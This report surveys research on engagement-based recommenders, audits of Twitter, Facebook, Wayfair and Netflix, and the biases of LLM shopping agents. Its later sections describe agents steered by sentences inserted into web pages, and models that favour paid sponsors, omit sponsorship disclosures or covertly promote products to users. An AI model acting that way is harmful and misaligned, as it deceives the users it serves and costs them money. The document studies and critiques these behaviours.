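Real systems can also fall between the two columns. Marking a post "not interested" states a preference, and X gives that feedback a weight of −43.2. If the person in the earlier example marked a few similar attacks and the predicted chance of them marking this one rose from 0.5% to 0.7%, the score for the attack on cyclists would fall from 0.324 to 0.238, below the score for the walk. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* welcomed the high weight on such feedback in the 2023 release because it let people improve their feeds, but argued that more explicit controls would be far better.

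### Agents rewarded for sales

A shopping agent has a version of the engagement problem if its developer rewards it for completed sales. Suppose it can recommend one of two coats. The first is in a flash sale, and the shopper has a 30% chance of buying it, but 40% of buyers regret it. The shopper has a 20% chance of buying the second, and only 5% of buyers regret it. A purchase counts as +1 for the shopper if they are glad they made it and −1 if they regret it.

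| | Coat in a flash sale | Ordinary coat |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sales | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Expected welcome purchases | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Expected regretted purchases | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Expected benefit to the shopper | 0.06 | 0.18 |

Training the agent on sales would favour the flash sale, although the ordinary coat is three times as good for the shopper. Subtracting returned goods from the agent's reward would help, and a shop has a reason to do this because returns cost it money. However, this wouldn't account for coats that people regret buying but keep.

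The session model also applies to a shopping basket. If an assistant suggests another product after each purchase, q is the chance that the shopper wants something more, and p is the chance that the latest suggestion tempts them to keep buying anyway. A basket of nine items instead of five could mean the assistant found four more useful things, or that it sold four the shopper didn't want. Walmart's sales figures for its assistant have the same ambiguity, which exists even without commissions and sponsorship, though these can add a motive to sell more.

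### The case for engagement

Engagement is plentiful, and a large amount of slightly misleading evidence can be more useful than a little accurate evidence. The average squared error of an estimate is

error = bias² + variance / number of observations

Suppose a curation agent wants to estimate how much someone values long articles. It has four unbiased survey answers, each with a variance of 1, which give a mean squared error of 1/4 = 0.25. It also has 1,000 viewing times, each with a bias of 0.3 and a variance of 4. Their error is 0.3² + 4/1,000 = 0.094, so they are the better guide. If their bias were 0.6, their error would be 0.364, and the survey would be better. Another million viewing times would hardly help, because more data reduces only the variance term, which is already just 0.004.

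The dispute about engagement is therefore partly about how large the bias is, which probably varies by type of content. A small survey, like the one suggested for pantry owners, could help measure it.

Engagement data also arrives quickly. A news app can detect within minutes that readers are abandoning an article halfway through, whereas a survey a week later would be too late to change who sees it. A music service can start tailoring recommendations to a new user after ten minutes of skipped songs, before asking any questions.

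Some engagement is hard to fake. Anyone can say they love documentaries, but watching one takes 90 minutes. Spending time or money on something at least shows that the person preferred it to the alternatives at that moment. Viewing time and purchases are much stronger evidence of preference than likes, because a like takes only a tap and automated accounts can produce them easily.

Long-term retention (whether people keep using a service over months) may track value better than session length. The session model shows why this could happen if people differ in how much their time is worth elsewhere. A busier user with W = 1.2 would respond differently to the two ways of reaching nine-video sessions. With the compulsive videos, this user's expected benefit is 4 − 4.8 = −0.8, so they stay away. With the videos that hold their interest for longer, it is 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, so they keep coming back.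 Session lengths among users with W = 1 would be the same in both cases, but the compulsive service would have fewer users.

Retention indicates benefit only if people leave when a service stops benefiting them. They may keep using it out of habit, because they misjudge how long they will stay, or because all their friends are on the same network. Like return visits, retention provides little information about any single item.

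A platform can use retention to choose its weights instead. It could give half its users a reply weight of 5 and the other half a weight of 2, then compare how many in each group are still active after six months. It would have to keep both versions unchanged for that time, which would be hard at X, which changed its reply weight in July and was preparing new models of reading time by October.

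## What audits and experiments on recommenders have found

Platforms often run comparisons like this but publish few of them. Outside researchers can audit a recommender by recording what it shows people and comparing that with an alternative. On Twitter and Facebook, researchers found that engagement-based ranking departs from what people say they want, particularly on politics, race and religion. At a furniture shop and on Netflix, by contrast, systems that learned from clicks and viewing helped people find more things they kept, finished or rated well.

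### What people said about their Twitter and Facebook feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 US users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed, as in Twitter's alternative chronological feed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

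Overall, people rated the tweets chosen by the algorithm only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet chosen by the algorithm would be rated higher than a recent one about 52% of the time. For tweets about political and social issues, people rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower than the most recent tweets, which corresponds to being rated higher about 45% of the time. The political tweets it chose were also much angrier, more partisan, and more hostile towards political opponents. People felt worse about the other political side after reading them.

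Twitter's experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. The extra time came with almost no increase in how much people said they wanted the tweets. This only partly supports critics of engagement-based ranking, because people didn't dislike the feed as a whole.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also judged tweets one at a time in a survey, rather than while scrolling through a feed. The algorithm also had some influence on the comparison feed, because people often follow accounts that it has shown them.

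Agan and colleagues audited two Facebook recommenders that learn from different kinds of behaviour. Feed ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them, which people tend to do quickly and automatically. People You May Know suggests new friends, and people usually think harder before adding one. Kleinberg and colleagues, two of whom worked on the audit, report that Feed ranked Black friends' posts lower for white users in the US, and vice versa. In India, it ranked Muslim friends' posts lower for Hindu users.

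The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for how interested people were in the content, yet users who answered a survey valued posts from both groups of friends equally. The friend suggestions showed no such bias, which fits the idea that Feed had learned from automatic reactions. But accepting a friend differs from reading a post in other ways too, so this comparison alone can't prove it. The researchers therefore built a simple recommender in a laboratory, where time pressure also seemed to increase the bias.

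Both audits describe old systems, so they can't show how large the gap is today. A 2026 study reported by 404 Media linked X's algorithm to ragebait, so angry posts may still do well there.

The long-run effect of a feed's ranking on people is also uncertain. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over up to three months. Kleinberg and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which people who disconnected from social media ended up happier, but those experiments removed the whole service, so they can't show how much of the harm came from the ranking.

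### Personalised rankings in shops

Shoppers can return what they don't want, which provides a check on recommendations that social media lacks. Korganbekova and Zuber (2024), in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, used this check in an experiment with 9 million customers of Wayfair, a US online furniture shop. For two years from January 2020, some customers saw rankings based on their browsing, and others saw a list of bestsellers. In the personalised group, someone who had clicked on blue dining chairs would find blue chairs near the top on their next visit.

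Customers in that group were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. An earlier experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba lasted only seven hours, too short to detect effects like these.

The fall in returns is good evidence that clicks can reveal what people will still want after delivery. But these shoppers probably thought more about their clicks than people do when reacting to a feed. The typical dining-chair shopper spent 15 minutes on the site over two visits, and the median chair cost $350.

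A list of bestsellers is also easy to beat. In the dining-chair category, the 50 most popular products had a median position of 74 in the personalised rankings, so a typical bestseller appeared on the second page. Repeat purchases are weaker evidence than returns, because someone who bought two chairs may just need two more. One of the researchers worked for Wayfair.

Korganbekova and Zuber also retrained Wayfair's algorithm using only the last seven days of each person's browsing. Its accuracy fell by nearly half, and in a model of how customers search and buy, the benefit to customers fell by about 30%, from $25 to $18. By contrast, language models did no better with longer histories in the tests by Yang and colleagues. The Wayfair algorithm had learned from past customers how browsing relates to later choices, which may explain why a longer record helped it so much.

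A shop could use the same data to push its most profitable products. Donnelly and colleagues looked for this in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (2024), using a large randomised experiment at an online retailer. Personalised rankings led people to search and buy more than bestseller lists did. The researchers also inferred the retailer's goals from its rankings and found that it gave some weight to profit. Even so, they estimated that personalisation substantially increased consumer surplus, which is the value of a purchase to the buyer minus its price.

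This supports the defenders of personalisation only if people's choices reflect what they want. The researchers inferred each product's value from customers' behaviour, so an impulse purchase the buyer regretted would count as a gain.

The benefit may also shrink if sellers change their prices in response. Kaye modelled hotel bookings and found that personalised rankings would raise consumer surplus by 2.3% of booking revenue if prices stayed the same. Once hotels adjusted their prices, they sold 4.5% fewer bookings, their profits rose by 4.9%, and total welfare fell. A plausible reason is that a hotel can charge more when the people who see it are mostly those who already like that kind of hotel. These are predictions from a model, but they suggest a harm that an experiment on one shop's rankings could miss.

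### Better recommendations on Netflix

The shop experiments compare personalisation with no personalisation. Most large services already personalise, so a more current question is what happens as their predictions improve. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, using 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made in that time.

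| Measure | Change with the improved recommender |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Titles watched for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter | +1.3% |
| Positive ratings | +0.57% |

These changes are small, but they come from only two months of work. Aridor and colleagues cite an estimate that going back to matrix factorisation would reduce the number of days on which people watch something by 4%. The gain in the experiment is about a twentieth the size of that reduction.

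The improved system recommended fewer of the most popular 5% of titles and more of the next 45%. The least popular half barely gained. Aridor and colleagues attribute this to how much evidence the system has about each title. If someone would love a moderately popular Danish thriller, a weaker recommender may be too unsure of the match and suggest a hit instead. A better one can make the match from the same data, but it still has too little evidence about films that hardly anyone has watched. This partly fits the model by Besbes and colleagues, which predicted that engagement-based systems would neglect items that only a few people love.

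Positive ratings rose by less than the number of titles played. People's later choices generally score lower than their earlier ones, so some of the extra viewing probably went to titles they liked less. Average title quality was similar in both groups, apart from slight falls in the share of positive ratings and in the share of titles watched for 30 minutes.

On balance, the experiment supports engagement-based learning for films and television. People found more titles that they kept watching and more that they rated well. But all the researchers worked for Netflix, and most of what they measured was engagement. As in the model of session length, an extra half-hour of viewing could mean that someone found a better series or that they had more trouble stopping.

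### Ranking by surveys and ratings

A recommender can also rank posts by what people say they want to see. Milli and colleagues tried this with the tweets from their audit. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based feed, and people felt happier reading it.

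The new feed's drawback was that it became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other political side, and less hostile by dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. On Facebook, by contrast, ranking by stated preferences showed people more posts from friends of another race or religion. On reflection, people may reject a bias against another race but stand by their dislike of a political opponent, so the preferences they endorse aren't necessarily fairer or more tolerant than their impulses.

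Milli and colleagues also tested a version that placed the less hostile tweet first when a user wanted two tweets equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. Both versions had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of which the engagement-based algorithm had selected. A platform could search thousands of posts for civil ones from the other side, so the drawback might be smaller in practice.

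The main obstacle is that few people answer surveys or press buttons such as "not interested", so platforms still rely mostly on engagement. A platform could predict most people's answers from those of a small sample, as with the survey of pantry owners. Milli and others had earlier proposed a method that counts passive behaviour, such as lingering on a tweet, only as far as it predicts what people say they want.

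A 2024 review by Cunningham and colleagues, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases user retention. It also found evidence that adding quality measures and survey answers about individual items can increase retention further. The review drew on a workshop with people from industry and academia and on public evidence, which is limited because platforms keep most of their results private.

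Netflix's recommender already learns from both plays and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which the company treats as early signs of whether members will stay. Surveys and ratings seem most useful for correcting engagement data, since neither is plentiful enough to replace it.

### How recommendations become training data

All these experiments compare recommenders that keep learning from choices they influenced. A recommender shows some items, people choose among them, and those choices become the data for its next version, even when someone chose an item only because it was at the top.

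Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop with 100 artificial users, whose tastes never changed. In each round, every user picked the item with the highest

score = expected utility × rank^(−0.8)

where rank is the item's position in the list. An item in tenth place has its utility multiplied by about 0.16, so it must look more than six times as good as the top item to win. Ten new items arrived each round, and the researchers repeated every simulation ten times.

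The similarity of two users' choices was the number of items both had chosen divided by the number that either had chosen. If two people each chose four items and had two in common, their similarity would be 2/6, or 33%. People with similar tastes should make some of the same choices, so the benchmark was the similarity under an ideal recommender that knew every user's true utilities.

Recommenders that the researchers trained only once made users slightly more alike at first than the ideal recommender would have, but the effect faded. When the researchers retrained the systems after every round, this excess similarity grew over time. That happened with matrix factorisation, content-based filtering, recommendations from friends and simple popularity rankings. The extra similarity brought no corresponding gain in utility, and the users it affected most tended to be worse off than the rest.

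In the Netflix and Wayfair experiments, better personalisation moved people away from the most popular items. This doesn't contradict Chaney and colleagues' result, because those experiments compared one recommender with another recommender or a bestseller list, not with ideal recommendations. Nobody knows what the ideal recommendations for real people would be, so that comparison is only possible in a simulation.

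The loop also distorts tests of new recommenders, because a test based on people's past choices favours systems that resemble the one they were using when they made those choices.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

A campaign on a large Chinese short-video platform provides evidence of the loop from real users. For a week in 2022, the platform promoted videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analysed a random sample of 200,000 users, half from the group that received the promotion.

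Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a small bonus to the reminders' ranking scores until one appeared in a treated user's feed. About 18% of treated users received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. The treated group used the app 14.75% more during those hours and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks later, long after the promotion had ended, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The reminders gave it new evidence, and it changed their feeds. Over the following eight weeks, the share of recommendations about games was 3.9% larger in the treated group than in the control group, and the share about cars was 1.8% smaller. The subjects that gained share tended to be those that already appeared often in celebrity fans' feeds.

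The researchers considered whether the reminders had worked as adverts for celebrities. People did become more likely to watch what the app recommended, but this happened across almost all topics and had no clear link to celebrity content. Their use of live streams, which the platform recommends separately, didn't change. Advertising is therefore less likely to be the main cause, and the lasting changes in the feed are hard to explain unless the recommender did some learning.

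Some of the evidence is weaker. The researchers couldn't observe the recommender's internal changes. They report that the effect on celebrity recommendations was largest for people who had already seen a moderate amount of such content, as their theory predicts, but the differences are too small to distinguish from chance. They also estimate that, among people who saw a reminder because of the promotion, late-night use rose by 93%, a surprisingly large effect for a single video, usually under 30 seconds long.

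The experiment measured how people used the new feeds, but not whether they were glad of it. Luo and colleagues describe the feeds as a better match for people's preferences, but people would behave the same way if the recommender had learned what keeps them using a feed against their better judgement. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that a recommender can learn from a brief change in what people see than that users benefited.

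### Recommenders that change what people like

In the cases so far, the loop has changed people's choices, but their tastes could have stayed the same. A recommender might also change their tastes. If news about one subject is easy to supply, a system trained to maximise engagement over several months could increase engagement by making its users care more about that subject.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to check before launch whether a recommender would shift its users' preferences. They train a model on past records to predict how people's preferences change with what they see, then run the new recommender on this model. They score its recommendations by the preferences people end up with, by those they started with, and by those they would have had if the recommendations had been random. A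 recommender that scores well only by the preferences people end up with has probably changed those preferences to suit its content. The researchers can then penalise such shifts during training.

Tests of the method used simulated users. The table shows how recommenders trained on the learned model of users scored under the simulation's true rules.

| Recommendations judged by | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
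|---|---|---|
| Preferences users ended up with | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Preferences users started with | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| Preferences users would have had with random recommendations | −1.83 | 4.43 |

The penalty lowered the first score by 14% but greatly improved the other two. A platform that measured only engagement would have chosen the recommender that served users' original tastes worst.

The learned model missed much of the harm done by the recommender without the penalty. It estimated the last score in the table as +1.48, when the true figure was −1.83, even though the simulated users behaved much more simply than real people do. Designers also have to decide which changes in taste are acceptable. Someone who comes to love opera because a music service introduced it gradually might be grateful, even though the recommendations would have scored badly by their original preferences.

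### Loops in an agent that buys

These loops matter to a shopping agent to different degrees.

| Loop | Evidence so far | Effect on an agent that buys from its own profile |
|---|---|---|
| The system offers what it already expects the person to like, so it doesn't discover other tastes | Simulations, with indirect support from the sleep-reminder experiment | Probably strong, because the person may see one option or none |
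| A temporary prompt produces new behaviour, which the system takes as taste | The sleep-reminder experiment | Possible whenever the agent learns from reactions to its own suggestions |
| Retraining on many people's choices makes them more alike than suits them | Simulation only | Likely only if the agent pools data across users |
| The system changes people's tastes to make them easier to satisfy | Simulation only | Possible if the developer rewards the agent for purchases over a long period |

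The first loop could be worse for a shopping agent than for a video app. The Chinese platform serves a typical user about 400 videos a day, so it has many chances to detect a mistake. An agent that buys someone's clothes may get 20 chances a year, and it makes each choice itself.

Suppose six of a person's last ten garments were grey. An agent that always buys the most common colour will make the next ten grey too. If it counts its own purchases as evidence, grey's share of the record will rise from 60% to 80%, although the person chose none of the new garments. If the person returns two of them and the agent removes those from the record, grey's share falls only to 78% (14 of 18 garments).

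The agent can avoid this by recording who made each choice. Purchases it made alone shouldn't count as evidence of the person's taste, but a complaint or an unprompted "I love this one" should. Chaney and colleagues similarly suggest recording which recommender system was running when people made their choices. In early tests, they also found that giving some choices more weight during retraining could raise utility and make users less alike. The agent could collect better evidence by occasionally showing the person a grey coat and a green one at the same price and letting them choose.

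## How sellers, sponsors and the agent's own biases bend its choices

When a shopping agent chooses a coat alone, the user's taste is only one of the things that affect its choice. The language model inside it has habits of its own, such as favouring products near the top of a page, and it also reacts to the badges and claims that sellers add. A simple way to write this is

score = known taste + the model's own tendencies + the effect of sellers' cues

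where known taste is what the agent has learned about the user, which may be much less than there is to know.

The other two terms matter more when the agent knows less. Suppose the buyer would be happier with coat A, but coat B has a bestseller badge that adds 1 to its score. The table applies the logit formula to this example.

| | Chance of choosing A, no badge | Chance of choosing A, badge on B |
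|---|---|---|
| Agent knows the buyer's taste well, so A leads by 3 | 95% | 88% |
| Agent barely knows it, so A leads by 0.5 | 62% | 38% |

The same badge lowers A's chance of being chosen by 7 percentage points in the first case and by 24 in the second, where it also makes B the more likely choice. Many agents may be closer to the second case, since giving GPT-5.2 people's histories raised its score by less than two points when it had to choose among products those people had viewed.

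### A simulated shop

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues measured these influences in a simulated online shop. They shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels at random, then fitted a logit model to the agents' choices. Because they assigned the labels at random, they could separate the labels' effect from that of product quality.

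The table shows what each change would do to a product that the agent otherwise picks 10% of the time. The figures for position follow from the fitted weights.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from the second row to the first | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

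As with the £24 for a plain shirt, the ratio of two weights turns a label into money. This model uses the logarithm of price, so the formula is

price ratio = exp(weight for the label / weight against log price)

For Claude Sonnet 4 and the "overall pick" label, this gives exp(1.060 / 1.623) = 1.92. The agent would be as likely to choose a $192 coat with the label as the same coat at $100 without it.

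Trusting the shop's endorsement can be reasonable, because such labels may indicate quality. The preference for the top row is harder to defend, although a real shop may put its best products there. Because of this preference, a seller can gain by paying for a high position, even though the "sponsored" label makes agents less likely to choose a product. No single position works best with every agent, because GPT-4.1 favoured the leftmost column and the other two models avoided it. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when they read a plain text list instead of a web page.

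Sellers can also rewrite their product descriptions for the agents. The researchers gave a language model a product's details and its competitors' market shares, and asked for a more appealing description without invented features. The new descriptions raised the product's share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised an iPhone cover's share by 23.6 points. If every seller did this, the gains might cancel out.

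The agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products, and a model update could change which ones. So someone whose taste in toothpaste hasn't changed might start receiving a different brand after an update.

These agents had no information about any particular shopper, so the experiment measured how the model's tendencies and the sellers' cues influenced choices with almost no user taste to compete with them. Telling the agents to prioritise price made them value the "overall pick" label much less. Besbes and colleagues later tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Labels, price and ratings affected choices in the same directions as before, and the effects of position again varied between models.

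### One persuasive sentence

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, used ABxLab, a tool that alters web pages before an agent reads them. They gave 17 models 50 pairs of similar products and told them to put the better product from each pair in a basket. In some trials, the tool inserted a sentence under one product's name, such as "This product is a best seller!" The table shows how many percentage points the sentence added to the chance that the agent would choose that product.

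| | Original products | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| People | 9.9 | Not tested | Not tested |

For all four models, the sentence mattered most when the ratings and prices matched and the agent had little else to base its choice on, as the coat example would predict. A claim that the review site Wirecutter had picked the product worked best, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which is a real discount and sensible to react to.

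The researchers conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every measure, but their results for persuasive sentences are more mixed. People judged only the original products, and on those, nine of the 17 models reacted less to persuasive sentences than people did. Agents gave far more weight to ratings than people did. A higher rating raised GPT-5's chance of choosing a product by 61.8 percentage points, compared with 5 for people. But only 30 people took part, and their reactions to ratings, prices and order were too small to distinguish from random variation.

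Information about the user strongly affected the agents' behaviour. When six of the models read that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, those recommendations had almost no effect. When they read that the user valued experts highly, they followed the recommendations almost every time and largely ignored price and ratings. A single line in a taste profile can therefore protect someone from a sales claim, but if the line is badly worded or exaggerated, it can make the agent easier to manipulate.

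Choice rates can't show how strong a cue is once the agent picks the product with that cue nearly every time. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. At equal prices, the agent chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time for each of six cues, but the price increase needed to cancel them out ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On a $200 pair of headphones, that is about $3 to $43. Their main model was GPT-4o, which is now old.

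### Whether newer models are harder to sway

A product's position in the list seems to affect a model's choice less when the model reasons for longer. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position affected the final choice mainly at low reasoning effort. The agents also inspected more products than human shoppers, but tended to skip the middle of the list.

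*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) audited hotel recommendations and found that models on average recommended a hotel only 2 to 4 points less often when it was lower on the list. But one older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. A user is therefore unlikely to know how much position affects their agent unless somebody has tested that model.

More reasoning doesn't remove the influence of persuasion. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that six leading models remained highly susceptible to attempts to steer them. Reasoning helped mainly the larger models resist pre-selected options, but it made agents more responsive to other kinds of influence. Cherep and colleagues report that plausible edits to product images also shifted the choices of both people and models that process images.

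Curation agents also have their own biases. *Polarization by Default* (Barrie, Bail and colleagues, 2026) audits how models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google select posts, and describes the models' biases as "poorly understood".

### When the agent's owner has something to sell

The company that runs an agent can influence it more directly than any seller, because it writes the agent's instructions. OpenAI has started to put adverts in ChatGPT, and a retailer may earn more if its assistant recommends the retailer's own brands. Donnelly and colleagues found that one retailer's rankings gave some weight to profit. They studied a conventional ranking system, but their finding shows that this kind of incentive can affect what shoppers see.

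*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models handle such a conflict. Each model was told to help people book flights, with a suggestion that it favour certain airlines, which paid the company a commission. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or an unsponsored one that cost little more than half as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5.

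On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users whose occupation or other details suggested they were well off, and to 49% of those who seemed poor. What an agent learns in order to help a user can therefore also affect how hard it sells to them, though some might defend the difference because richer people mind the extra cost less.

The experiment shows what models do when a company asks them to favour sponsors, but it doesn't measure how often companies ask. A short instruction from the user may also reduce this favouritism. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a request of about 30 tokens (word fragments) removed the preference for sponsored products in all 12 models tested. The request didn't solve the problem of harmful sponsored products, such as predatory loans.

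Human shoppers are vulnerable to sponsored advice too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, after secretly marking a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
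| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% |

The warning and labels made too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Hiding the promotion made it less effective, but also very hard to notice. Only about 15% of people in that group said they had noticed any bias.

The evidence that the persuasion harmed anyone is weaker. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably no worse than the others, and people in every group were about equally willing to give up their book for $1. But after learning about the promotion, about 5% of people in the persuasion groups gave up a book they had decided to keep, compared with about 1% of those who had used the search engine. A sponsor with an inferior or overpriced product could do more damage.

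Advertising may also reduce what agents learn about their users. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites a survey in which some people said they would be less willing to use personalisation if their assistant showed adverts. If users tell the agent less, its choices will depend more on its own biases and on sellers' cues.

Future advertising could change the model's internal workings. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes finding the parts of a language model linked to particular brands and selling advertisers a chosen level of influence over them. This is a research proposal, but users would find such influence hard to notice.

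### Shops that keep outside agents out

An outside agent may ignore a shop's adverts and compare the shop's prices with those of its rivals, so the shop has a commercial reason to block it. The shop also has security reasons, since the agent may log in to a customer's account and spend money.

These motives are central to a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop for its users. Amazon sued in November 2025, claiming that Comet accessed customers' accounts covertly and created security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to stop people using agents because agents don't look at adverts, according to InternetUA's *Компанія Amazon програла у суді справу про заборону інструментів ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters story. In March 2026, a federal court in California temporarily barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon.

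The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on August 4. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers under the federal anti-hacking law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that when someone sends an agent to Amazon, the user accesses Amazon's computers, rather than Perplexity.

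The same court had ruled in 2016 that Facebook could revoke another company's access even though users had given that company their passwords, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the August ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place in September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

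The ruling settled only whether Amazon could keep its temporary ban, and it doesn't require shops to make their sites work with agents. If shops block outside agents by technical means, a user who wants help there will have to rely on the shop's own assistant, which may know their purchases well but works for the seller.

### Turning a taste profile against its owner

A good preference model estimates how much someone would pay for a coat, when they are most easily tempted and what their purchases mean. These estimates help an agent serve its user, but would also be valuable to a seller.

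Suppose the coat buyer would pay up to $300 for a coat that normally costs $220. At the normal price, they end up $80 better off. A seller who knew their limit could charge $290 and leave them only $10 better off. Personalised prices can also go down, so someone who would pay only $200 might get a discount. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) cites studies in which personalised pricing substantially raised sellers' profits, with mixed effects on different buyers. It also cites studies in which browsing histories alone predicted well what people would pay.

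Alavi and Nozari's experiment suggests that shopping agents could inadvertently reveal the most their users would pay. A language model shopped for headphones by talking to a seller's agent for up to four turns. In half of the 720 conversations, the model had a description of its user, such as a consultant who often takes long flights. In the other half, it had a dollar budget that it was told to keep secret. A separate model then read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

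Every extra $100 in the user's true limit raised the estimate by about $100 with the descriptions, but by only $21 with the secret budgets. Deleting all mentions of the user's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations barely helped, because the agent's questions still revealed what the user could afford. For instance, an agent that hesitates over a $40 difference probably doesn't represent a rich traveller.

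The researchers wrote the descriptions to suggest particular spending limits, so the result may partly show that two language models share stereotypes. Real consultants vary much more in what they would pay for headphones. The experiment shows a plausible way for sellers to infer a price limit, but it doesn't show that any seller is using it. Someone whose agent negotiates for them may be safer giving it a confidential limit than details about their life.

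A seller could also time its offers for when the user is likely to give in to temptation. In the temptation model, the pantry's owner picks crisps over fruit when enrichment carries too little weight. If that usually happens late in the evening, a considerate agent would wait until morning to ask about snacks, while a seller with the same estimate would advertise crisps at 11 p.m. The model implies this possibility, but no case of it is documented here.

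Purchases can reveal sensitive facts the person never stated. Regular orders of glucose test strips suggest diabetes, and a sudden interest in cots suggests a pregnancy the family may not have announced. An agent needs some of this information, for instance to avoid choosing sugary snacks, but an insurer or employer could misuse it. The models in Wu and colleagues' flight test similarly inferred users' wealth from details in their requests and adjusted their recommendations.

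### Proposed safeguards

The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues that AI agents should have a legal duty of loyalty to their users, similar to that of human estate agents. An estate agent can't represent both buyer and seller because one wants a low price and the other a high one. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* says an acceptable alternative would be to ensure that people at least understand when an agent works for a company.

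The main objection to a duty of loyalty is that it is hard to enforce when nobody can observe what the user really wants. If an agent buys crisps, a court can't easily tell whether it served the user's taste or exploited a weakness. A ban on undisclosed commissions would be easier to enforce, because payments leave records. But the ban wouldn't stop a retailer's assistant from favouring the retailer's own brands.

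In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive advertising. Wu and colleagues explain that this can include a ranking that looks objective but hides that companies paid for their positions. Many models in their tests failed to mention sponsorship. Even Claude Opus 4.5, which seldom favoured sponsors, left it out in 98% of the cases measured.

But telling people about sponsorship may not protect them, since more than half of the warned participants in the e-book experiment still chose a sponsored book. Labels might be more useful to a shopping agent, which can read every label and follow an instruction to ask for unsponsored alternatives.

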